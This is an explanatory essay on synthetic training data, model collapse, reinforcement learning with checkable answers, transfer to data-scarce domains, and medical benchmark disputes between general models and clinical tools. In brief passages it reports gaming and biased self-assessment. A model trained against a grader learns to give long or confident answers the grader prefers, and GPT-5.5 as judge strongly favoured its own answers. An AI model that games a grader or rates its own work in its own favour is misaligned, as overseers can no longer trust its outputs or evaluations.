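*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rephrased text with textbook-style synthetic text in an experiment with over 1,000 models. Rephrased text worked best when it made up about 30 percent of the training mix. Models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse in many areas, especially when there wasn't much of it. Models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily generate better training text than smaller ones, so rephrasing can take fairly little compute. Developers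 already rephrase text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens.

Rephrasing helps even though rewording a text adds no new facts about the world. One reason is that a model that sees a fact in several wordings can't rely on memorizing one of them. Another is that the model doing the rewriting adds things it learned from its own training data, so the new model learns from that data indirectly.

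*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that help to separate these explanations. In one set, SmolLM2, a small outside model that had trained on good mathematics and code data, rewrote educational web pages. New models then trained on the original pages and the rewrites. The best share of rewrites rose with the compute budget, but it depended heavily on the test. It reached 100 percent for mathematics and code, but levelled off at 77 percent for question answering and 32 percent for general web text.

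Roberts and colleagues' largest model had 22 billion parameters, and how much it improved depended on the type of text. Training on a mix with 32 percent rewrites, instead of on the web pages alone, cut its loss on programming languages from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte of text. On Wikipedia the loss fell only from 0.726 to 0.716, and on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, it didn't improve. The rewrites mostly added what SmolLM2 had learned and the web pages lacked. This fits Qin and colleagues' forecast that paraphrasing does little for large models on the kind of text already in their training data.

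A second set of experiments removed the outside knowledge by making each rewriter the same size as the model it helped to train and training it on the same 5 billion tokens. Models trained on the mixture of real and rewritten text still beat the best model trained on real text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, a model trained only on repeated real text got worse after three passes. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports an even larger effect from a rewriter trained to stay faithful to its source and to focus on what the new model had not yet learned. It made the text worth up to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition did.

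Rewriting takes extra computation, but not a prohibitive amount. Reading and rewriting a token takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, and training on a token takes about 6 per parameter of the new model. If the rewriter is the same size as the new model, rewriting the entire training set would add two thirds to the computation needed for training. If it is much smaller, the added computation is negligible.

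Rewriting training text helps broadly when models are small and text is very scarce. In large models, the clear gains have been in subjects that the rewriting model covered better than the original text did. A frontier lab can't count on those gains because it has no better model to do the rewriting.

### Model collapse

Many people have worried that synthetic text causes model collapse, the gradual decline of a series of models in which each learns from text written by earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous with a 2024 study in Nature. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* describes one of their examples, in which a passage about church architecture degraded from one model to the next until the last repeated a phrase about jackrabbits.

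A model's output contains fewer rare words and unusual facts than its training data, partly because rare things may not turn up in a finite sample and partly because developers usually set models to favour likely words. A model trained on that output produces text with even less variety. If each generation keeps 90 percent of the previous one's variety, only about 35 percent remains after ten generations.

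The severe results came from an artificial set-up in which each model learned only from the previous model's output. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, keeping even 10 percent real data greatly reduced the decline. *Collapse or Thrive* compares three ways of handling the data. When each generation's text replaced all earlier text, the models collapsed. When synthetic text was added to the real text and the models trained on all of it, they remained stable, even as the share of real text shrank towards zero. When the text accumulated in the same way but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of it, performance declined slowly.

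The web resembles the second and third cases more than the first, because old human text stays online and people keep adding to it. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announces a theoretical result, and the researchers think a single data point from outside could be enough to prevent collapse. But *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which as little as 1 percent synthetic data caused collapse and a bigger model did not reliably prevent it.

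*ForTIFAI*, published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026, proposes a remedy based on the tendency of models to assign very high probabilities to text they generated. During training, the model skips every token to which it already assigns a probability above a threshold such as 90 percent.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested this on two models with about a billion parameters over six stages. At each stage the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added one new portion of real text, so the real share fell from 100 percent to about 15 percent. They counted a model as failed when it scored below 75 percent on questions about the first portion of text, where guessing would score 50 percent. With the new method, models lasted 2.3 times as long before failing.

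The new method did not stop the decline. On a mixture of encyclopedia text, common-sense questions and mathematics problems, one model's average score fell from 58.8 to 52.9 percent over the stages with ordinary training, and ended at 55.5 percent with the new method. The datasets were small, and the models went over each one up to ten times per stage. Nobody pretrains a frontier model that way, so the factor of 2.3 is probably a poor guide to how much synthetic text a frontier model could tolerate.

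*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) suggests that collapse is partly a result of how researchers set up the training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers, five times over. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent, but it became overconfident. On the 20 percent of test questions where its confidence was highest, accuracy fell from 87 to 80 percent.

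Most of the overconfidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a common sampling setting that discards unlikely words. When Sumit and colleagues removed both, the variety of the model's answers stayed the same for all the rounds they measured, although they ran this version only once. The result has a neat mathematical explanation. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let ∇ log p(y) be the change in its parameters that would make y more likely. The average change, when a model trains on its own answers, is

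Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A model that studies an unfiltered sample of its own answers doesn't get systematically worse, and it doesn't learn anything either. To improve, it needs information from somewhere else.

### Practice with checkable answers

A checker is one way to supply that information. In reinforcement learning, the training program multiplies each change by a reward r(y), so the average becomes Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y). This would still be zero if every answer earned the same reward, so the model learns only from the difference in reward between answers that pass and answers that fail. If only correct answers earn a reward, the average change makes correct answers more likely.

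Mathematics and code suit this method because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A program can verify a formal proof line by line. Developers can produce many new problems by changing the numbers in an old one or removing a working function from a program. A model can then practise on new problems for as long as the developer is willing to pay for computation, whereas a fixed set of documents can only be reread.

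The method still depends on pretraining, because a model that never finds a correct answer has nothing to learn from. If each attempt at a problem has a one in ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81 percent. If each has a one in a thousand chance, that falls to under 2 percent, and nearly all the computation is wasted. A base model weakened by a shortage of text in some field would therefore have more trouble improving through practice there.

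### Whether the gains carry over to other fields

The best reason to expect broad gains is the jump from GPT-4o to o3 on a capabilities index. Much of that jump came from reinforcement learning and little from pretraining. Practice in mathematics could help elsewhere because a model that has learned to break a problem into steps, notice a contradiction and try another approach can use the same methods on a contract or a diagnosis.

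A similar effect occurs in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of a text collection with Python code and tested the models only on tasks in ordinary language. The code doubled the effective amount of data. Training on one field can evidently help in others, at least when text is scarce.

But capability indexes probably overstate how far the gains from reinforcement learning spread. A benchmark needs answers that someone can mark quickly and consistently, so benchmarks tend to cover the same kinds of task that suit checkable rewards. Such an index can rise a lot while models improve much less at tasks like judging whether a business plan is sensible.

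Developers' training methods also suggest that transfer is incomplete. DeepSeek trained separate specialists before combining them, which it would have had little reason to do if practice in mathematics had improved everything else as much as it improved mathematics. This evidence is indirect, since some of those specialists may have needed their own training for reasons of style or format.

How well practice in mathematics makes up for a field's missing documents probably depends a lot on whether the field is difficult because of its reasoning or its facts. A model can't learn the safe dose of a drug or last year's change to a tax rule from algebra. It has to get those facts from text, either in training or by looking them up. Where facts are the main obstacle, mathematics practice is a poor substitute for documents, though it may help the model use the ones it finds.

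Developers can also try to make answers checkable in more fields. Medical exam questions, for instance, have known answers, and a program can compare a forecast with what later happened. For open-ended work, a grading model like DeepSeek's extends reinforcement learning to almost anything an expert can describe, but the grader makes mistakes.

A grader that judges 90 percent of both right and wrong answers correctly can still pass mostly wrong answers when the problems are hard. If the model being trained is right half the time, 90 percent of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right only 5 percent of the time, that share falls to about 32 percent. Random grading errors mainly slow training down, because correct answers still pass more often than wrong ones. Systematic errors are worse. If the grader tends to prefer long or confident answers, the model will learn to give long or confident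 answers.

Research on synthetic data supports the same conclusion. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yi and colleagues, who used an outside checker to filter a model's output before training on it. The models improved at first, but the gains later levelled off or reversed unless the checker was perfectly reliable. A checker can be close to perfect for arithmetic, but not for legal advice. Nor can a model's own judgement easily replace the outside checker. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse under certain assumptions, but when Sumit and colleagues tried this kind of filtering in a single run, it made the overconfidence worse.

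In fields like law and medicine, then, developers are increasingly short of time from experts who can write good problems, set the criteria and notice when a grader is rewarding the wrong thing. That time is expensive, so developers have a reason to invest in one field at a time, though not necessarily to build a separate model for each.

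## How a model makes use of scarce domain data

A developer with only a little text from one field can get more out of it by starting with a model already trained on other text. Researchers call this transfer. A model trained on billions of web pages has already learned grammar, common facts and how arguments are usually structured, so it only has to learn what is specific to medical records from a small set of them. The less domain text a developer has, the more a broad base model helps. This counts against the prediction that scarcity leads to separate models. An experiment from 2026 suggests that small specialized models can do surprisingly well if developers mix in the domain text early, but the same method could also work for a general model.

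### Measuring transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes on code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch, and others had first learned from ordinary text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

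D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from ordinary text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. (These exponents have nothing to do with the α and β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.)

Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 300 million characters of Python. D_F^0.18 is about 33.6 and N^0.38 is about 2,630, so D_T is 19,000 × 33.6 × 2,630, or roughly 1.7 billion characters. The model performs as if it had learned from 2 billion characters of Python, 6.6 times what the developer has. The same calculation for other amounts gives:

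| Python available | Multiplier with 1 billion parameters | Multiplier with 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million characters | 245 | 590 |
| 30 million characters | 38 | 90 |
| 300 million characters | 6.6 | 14 |

The multiplier shrinks as the domain data grows, so a broad base model helps developers with the least data most. It also rises with model size, which favours whoever has the biggest base model. A model ten times larger transfers 2.4 times as much, about the same gain as from a hundred times more fine-tuning data. Models trained from scratch on a fixed amount of Python soon stopped improving as they got bigger, while pretrained models kept improving.

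A model also benefits more from pretraining on data close to the target domain. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the worked example, this would raise D_T to about 3.6 billion characters, roughly double the earlier figure.

Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, and they hadn't tuned their training settings for it. The formula also breaks down when domain data is plentiful. With plenty of Python, small models pretrained on text did worse than small models trained from scratch. The researchers called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining had set the parameters in a pattern that later training couldn't fully undo. They didn't check whether better settings would have prevented it, and large models may behave differently.

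*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of a broad base more directly. It compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on between 20 billion and 4 trillion tokens of general web text. All of them were similarly poor at mathematics. After another 20 billion tokens of mathematical text, the versions with longer general pretraining were better at it. The extra web text had helped them learn more from the mathematical text.

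Large models seem to benefit from domain text too. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers trained general models further on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The further-trained models beat their general counterparts at every size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the saving in computation grew with size, although the researchers had expected larger models to gain less. The study measured only how well the models predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence of how well they would do professional work. But it supports deriving specialized models from general ones, since every model it further trained started from a general base.

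### Evidence from languages

Languages are a good test of transfer because public text in many of them has long been scarce. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some measured how many tokens a model trained equally on two languages needed to match a model trained on only one of them. It would need twice as many if the second language had no effect. Related languages such as Spanish and Catalan helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. On average, though, the second language hindered learning, especially when the two used different scripts.

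Longpre and colleagues also estimated what it takes to add languages to a model without making it worse at any of them. Their formula is:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages and D is the number of tokens per language. The results were φ = 0.11, which means extra languages use up some of the model's capacity, and ψ = −0.04, which means each language needs a little less text of its own.

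To cover four times as many languages, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32 percent less text per language. Training it would take about 3.8 times as much computation, only slightly less than training four separate models. Pooling the languages in one model therefore mainly saves text, which makes it useful to a developer who is short of text.

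They then compared training a model for one language from scratch with continuing from a shared multilingual model. At 2 billion parameters, continuing from the shared model was better for runs shorter than 144 billion tokens, and starting from scratch was better for runs longer than 283 billion. In between, the better choice depended on the language. Nepali has about 4 billion usable tokens, far below the crossover, and few professional fields are likely to have enough text of their own to reach it. A better shared model would probably raise the crossover.

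A broadly trained base model still needs to be adapted. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) report in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* that models covering very many languages do worse than versions adapted to a single language, and that the difference is greatest for small models. They found that enlarging an English base model during adaptation helped because it gave the model more capacity for the new language.

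### Evidence from robots

Robot data is far scarcer than text. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a project that needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations. Robots also differ in arms, grippers and cameras, so data from one may not suit another.

Researchers have tried pooling data from different robots. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a dataset from 22 kinds of robot and a model, RT-1-X, trained on it. RT-1-X beat the original methods in four of five settings with little data, but where data was plentiful it did no better than a model trained for that robot. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Data from other robots readily helped a robot with a moderate amount of its own data, but a robot with a large dataset gained less until the developers added a special training method.

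Pooling has also reduced the amount of new data that each task requires. A separate review, also called *Physical AI* (2026), describes blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute in which a pretrained robot model matched single-task training while using a third to a fifth of the task data. *RoboCasa365* (2026) reports a roughly threefold reduction in simulation. Some skills have carried over to a new robot without any task data from that robot. In tests of *π0.7* (2026), a single-arm robot put shirts into bags although the developers had recorded that task only on a two-armed robot.

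Specialized models keep a small advantage in some of this work. In *Being-H0.5* (2026), the versions tuned for individual robots did best on most kinds of task, and the version shared by all robots was close behind. Without broad pretraining, the shared version fell well behind the specialized ones. A general robot model apparently needs broad pretraining even more than a specialized one does.

Pooling data can also hurt performance. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), two-legged robots did worse with pooled data than with their own data alone when most of the pool came from four-legged robots and much of it showed poor performance. He and Xu cite a study in which carefully choosing each dataset's share, instead of weighting all datasets equally, improved results by over 40 percent. A model could likewise do worse in a small field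 if a developer added that field's data to a much larger pool without carefully choosing the proportions.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store what the model learned before, so a model can improve at chemistry and get worse at other tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. He and Xu describe a case in which training a model to control a robot left it unable to describe the scene in front of it. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that models forget more when the new data is unlike their pretraining data, which makes the risk greatest in unusual fields.

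The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing some general text into the fine-tuning data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained very small models on English and then on Spanish. They had to fine-tune slowly to limit the loss of English unless they used replay, which let them fine-tune quickly with little forgetting.

Replay can also make a model better at the target domain. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, fine-tuned 150-million-parameter models on only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Adding general text helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data, though for code the figure was only 1.09. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up 0.035 percent of Common Crawl, replay raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2 percent.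 Even a developer who cares only about Basque therefore has a reason to keep general text in the training mix until the end.

### Mixing in domain text from the start

An organization with private data usually downloads a general model and fine-tunes it. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that this often costs more than it saves, and that developers should also mix domain text into pretraining, a method the company calls specialized pretraining. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

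The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, nearly all of them general web text. In each pretraining run, they mixed in one of three domain datasets, which covered music (mostly written in a text notation), chemistry and mathematical proofs. The domain text made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training tokens. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, so the model went over it about 13 times at a 2 percent share and about 33 times at 5 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the same domain text until its loss on held-out text stopped falling. The comparison models were pretrained only on web text and fine-tuned the same way.

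| Domain | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A figure of 133 percent means that the small model outperformed the 3-billion-parameter model, which had ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuning. The reductions in loss matter a fair amount at this scale, although they look tiny. The specialized models scored up to 6 percentage points higher on a mathematics test and up to 4 points higher on a music theory test.

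Overfitting seems to explain why scarce domain data is more useful in pretraining than in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a model sees only domain text, and its loss on new domain text began to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, the general text around each domain document makes memorization less of a problem, so the model can usefully go over the domain text many more times. Replay, which mixes general text into fine-tuning, has a similar purpose, but adding 10 or 20 percent general text did not make fine-tuning work as well as pretraining on the domain data.

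*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with DatologyAI's study, reported a more modest result. Its models saw the domain text at most once during pretraining, and after full fine-tuning they were hardly any better at the domain than models that first saw it in fine-tuning. The benefit appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models again on a different subject, because the models with early exposure forgot less. DatologyAI's gains therefore probably depend on heavy repetition.

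Studies disagree about how much repetition is safe. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), from Apple, puts the figure at 15 to 20 passes when the scarce text is mixed with general text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that about five passes were best for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Their domain sets made up at least 2.5 percent of the training run before any repetition, against 0.15 percent in the company's experiment, so each extra pass displaced much more web text. This may explain part of the disagreement. They also found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size, as long as the total training text grew in proportion. That is encouraging for large models, but the low figure for medical text suggests that repetition might help less with medicine than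 with mathematical proofs.

### When the smaller model pays for itself

Fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter model avoids the cost of pretraining, but each use costs more than it would with a specialized 1-billion-parameter model. DatologyAI's researchers estimate that the specialized model becomes cheaper overall after it has served about 1 trillion tokens.

A rough count of operations gives a figure of the same order. Pretraining the small model takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the small model saves 4 billion operations per token and recovers its pretraining compute after 300 billion tokens. A hospital group making 200,000 requests a day at 2,000 tokens each would reach 300 billion tokens in about two years and 1 trillion in about seven, by which time the model would be badly out of date.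 Only heavy users would therefore see a net saving.

By the same count, a model a third of the size always breaks even after serving 1.5 times as many tokens as it was pretrained on. A specialized model that needed as much general pretraining as Olmo 3, which used 5.5 trillion tokens, would have to serve more than 8 trillion tokens to break even.

The comparison also favors the small model, because the 3-billion-parameter model had trained on only 200 billion tokens. An organization can download open models trained on many trillions. Going by Borodin and colleagues' results, such a model would probably be a much stronger starting point. A fairer test would compare the specialized model with the best open model of an affordable size, fine-tuned with replay. Nobody has tested the method at frontier scale. The gains grew as the company's models went from 300 million to 3 billion parameters,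 but the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

### Who should build a separate model

The case for a separate model is strongest when the domain data is unlike web text. DatologyAI's researchers tested this with translation from English to Japanese. Adding translated sentences to pretraining cut the final loss by about 2 percent when Japanese made up 10 percent of the general text, and by about 5 percent when it made up 0.1 percent.

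There also has to be enough data. A set of 300 million tokens kept its benefit throughout the longest runs, but with 3 million the models overfitted, and with 30 million it was better to add the domain text near the end of pretraining. The model also has to be used heavily enough to reach the break-even point. Music notation or machine logs from a large company might meet all of these conditions, but a small law firm's files almost certainly wouldn't.

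A general developer could use the same recipe. In the company's experiments, devoting up to 5 percent of the mix to domain text had little effect on the model's general loss. Thirteen passes over 300 million tokens come to 3.9 billion tokens, about 0.012 percent of DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Fifty such datasets would take up only 0.6 percent of the run.

But spreading the data so thinly might not work. Li and colleagues cite research in which models failed to learn fact-heavy material at all when it made up less than a certain share of the mix. A developer could avoid this by concentrating the domain text in a late stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues used a stage of 100 billion tokens to strengthen Olmo 3's code and mathematics. In a stage of that size, the same 3.9 billion tokens would be 3.9 percent of the mix.

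A general developer can't do any of this with data it doesn't have. A bank or drug company that refuses to share its records needs its own model, but it doesn't have to pretrain one from scratch. Kotha and Liang ask developers to release base models from just before the end of pretraining, when training steps are still large. In their small experiments, adding the target data at that point made it worth 2.8 to 9.9 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. With such a model, the bank or drug company could keep its data private and still build on trillions of tokens of general text that someone else had paid to process.

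## How domain models have fared against general models

If scarce domain data gave the best return and separate models captured it best, domain models should beat general ones in their own fields. Narrow foundation models do still lead in work on proteins, genomes, weather and board games. But general models have overtaken specialized language models in finance and competitive programming, and they have caught up with dedicated provers in contest mathematics. In medicine, which kind does better depends on the task and the source of the questions.

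### Answering doctors' questions

Medicine has had the most direct comparisons and the angriest disputes about them. Many involve OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer clinical questions for doctors. Both search medical literature or reference articles and use a language model to write an answer from the results. Comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5 therefore means comparing two language models, one of which has a medical library and instructions suited to doctors.

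*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items, and the general models did better. Nature Medicine published an expanded version in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria, and 100 real questions from clinicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 graded each answer to the clinicians' questions without knowing which system had written it.

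On MedQA, the general models got 97.4, 94.2 and 90.2 percent of the 500 questions right, and the clinical tools got 89.6 and 88.4 percent. The best general model got 39 more questions right than the better clinical tool, but the weakest got only three more, which could easily be chance. The general models also did better on HealthBench and on the real questions.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, raising objections that Kucharski describes in *Benchmark bickering*. It argued that general models had already seen the test questions and answers, a problem called contamination. It also complained that HealthBench rewards style, citing an example in which its answer scored 20 percent worse for lacking a particular email header. It pointed out that the researchers had added the real questions only after peer reviewers criticized the other two tests. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist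 Versus Specialist*, the company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had once asked for access to its system to power their own AI tool. The researchers stood by the study and said they had disclosed their relevant interests.

The contamination objection is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly favour either side, because the language models inside clinical tools may have seen the same questions. OpenEvidence has also promoted its own perfect scores on such tests, first on the licensing exam in 2025 and then on MedQA in September 2026. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the company's new model, Darwin, answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, against 99.7 percent for Claude Fable 5, 99.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages correspond to two, five and six wrong answers, so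 MedQA is now too easy to show which system is better.

The real questions are stronger evidence. Two outside experts told Spichak they found this part of the study the most convincing. But one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought physicians' overall impressions would favour general models because those models write more fluently.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Practising physicians, 149 in all, compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written them. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points,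 against −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. The physicians often rated two systems' answers about equally accurate, as they did in about 45 percent of comparisons between Gemini and Claude.

GPT-5.5 probably lost partly because its answers were short. It gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

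OpenEvidence ran the survey for this study, which is an obvious worry, although none of the researchers works for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2 percent completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without an account.

The source of the questions may matter even more. The real questions in the Nature Medicine study came from an enterprise version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In each study, the side whose users had supplied the questions won. Doctors may have learned what each tool is good at and chosen accordingly. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

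That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won when physicians compared answers to HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. In the Nature Medicine study, a panel of three AI models had judged HealthBench answers and put the general models ahead. To test how far AI judges can be trusted, Feng and colleagues gave three AI models the same comparisons as the physicians. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

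### Advice on difficult cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, and its 2026 revision covers recent models. Its 100 cases were based on written consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each case also had ten variants, which changed details that should not affect the advice. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. An AI grader checked which of these actions each system recommended, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

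The score combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is precision, the share of a system's recommended actions that were appropriate. R is recall, the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. Both give more weight to actions with more serious consequences, so a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Cautious advice that omits important actions therefore scores badly. For example, a system with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall would score 72 percent.

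The four clinical tools, from AMBOSS, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health, outscored the best four general models as a group and made the fewest severe errors. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, usually because it left something out. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent. The clinical tools were also less easily misled by the changed details. AMBOSS's tool scored highest, at 86.15 percent according to the company's own announcement, *Independent benchmark* (2026).

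General models and clinical tools scored closer together in the first version of the benchmark. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists AMBOSS at 62.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9, Glass Health at 59.0 and GPT-5 at 58.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored higher than Glass Health, a clinical tool.

Some of the clinical tools' advantage comes from their instructions. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, general models improved and clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already had carefully written instructions. General models also improved when a strong second model reviewed their advice. A hospital could make both changes without training a model. But the clinical tools stayed ahead with every prompt the researchers tried, so their sources or search software probably help too.

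These results may not fully carry over to what doctors see on their screens. Wu and colleagues ran the main test through programming interfaces. Some of the same products scored lower when they tested them by hand, though on different dates.

These studies are good evidence that a product designed for doctors can beat a general chatbot at clinical advice. They are much weaker evidence for the value of medical training data, because a company can get the same advantage from search and instructions alone.

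### Whether medical training improves a model

Comparing a model with and without medical training comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. Six were medical models, and these usually did better than the general models they were built from. One of them, the 32-billion-parameter Baichuan-M2, also outperformed much larger general models such as MiniMax M2.

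The best general models still had the highest win rates. On tasks with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro had a win rate of 66 percent, against 60 percent for the largest medical model, Baichuan-M3. On open-ended tasks, two OpenAI models led with 64 and 62 percent. Baichuan-M3 was third with 57 percent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50 percent and Gemini 3 Pro at 47 percent. A small OpenAI model was one of the judges on the open-ended tasks, so OpenAI's lead there may be somewhat inflated, given GPT-5.5's bias towards its own answers.

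Earlier attempts at medical training often made models worse. In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues compared 12 biomedical models with the general models they were built from on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the 12 had become worse. Forgetting during fine-tuning might explain this. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Warner and colleagues chose only recent medical models and left out older ones whose base models were badly out of date. Developers seem to have become better at adding medical training without making the original model worse. But a hospital can also consider general models other than the one a medical model was built from, and for most written tasks the strongest general model would be at least as good.

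### Predictions from hospital records

Domain models have beaten general language models most clearly on hospital records. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They tested whether models could use a patient's notes to predict outcomes such as death within 30 days, readmission or an insurer's refusal to pay.

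The study measured performance by AUROC, which for readmission is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was later readmitted than to one who was not. Guessing scores 50 percent and perfect ranking scores 100. Without task-specific training, both general and specialized models scored between 37 and 72 percent on four of the five tasks. With fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64 to 6.75 percent. It also worked on records from another health system, so what it had learned was not specific to one hospital.

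Both the domain and general models were fine-tuned for the tasks, so this is a good test of whether pretraining on private records helps. The researchers had no obvious bias towards domain models, since four of them also worked on the comparison in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate.

The result also fits older evidence. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), small models trained on clinical notes beat general models that used similar compute. They also beat PubMedGPT, a larger model trained on published medical papers. Training on published papers evidently helps a model learn medicine more than it helps it read a doctor's hurried notes. The researchers estimated that a small clinical model would recover its pretraining cost after about 40 billion tokens of use, which would take a hospital group 100 days at 400 million tokens a day. The specialized models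 in DatologyAI's experiment would take much longer to recover theirs, largely because the older models were cheap to pretrain.

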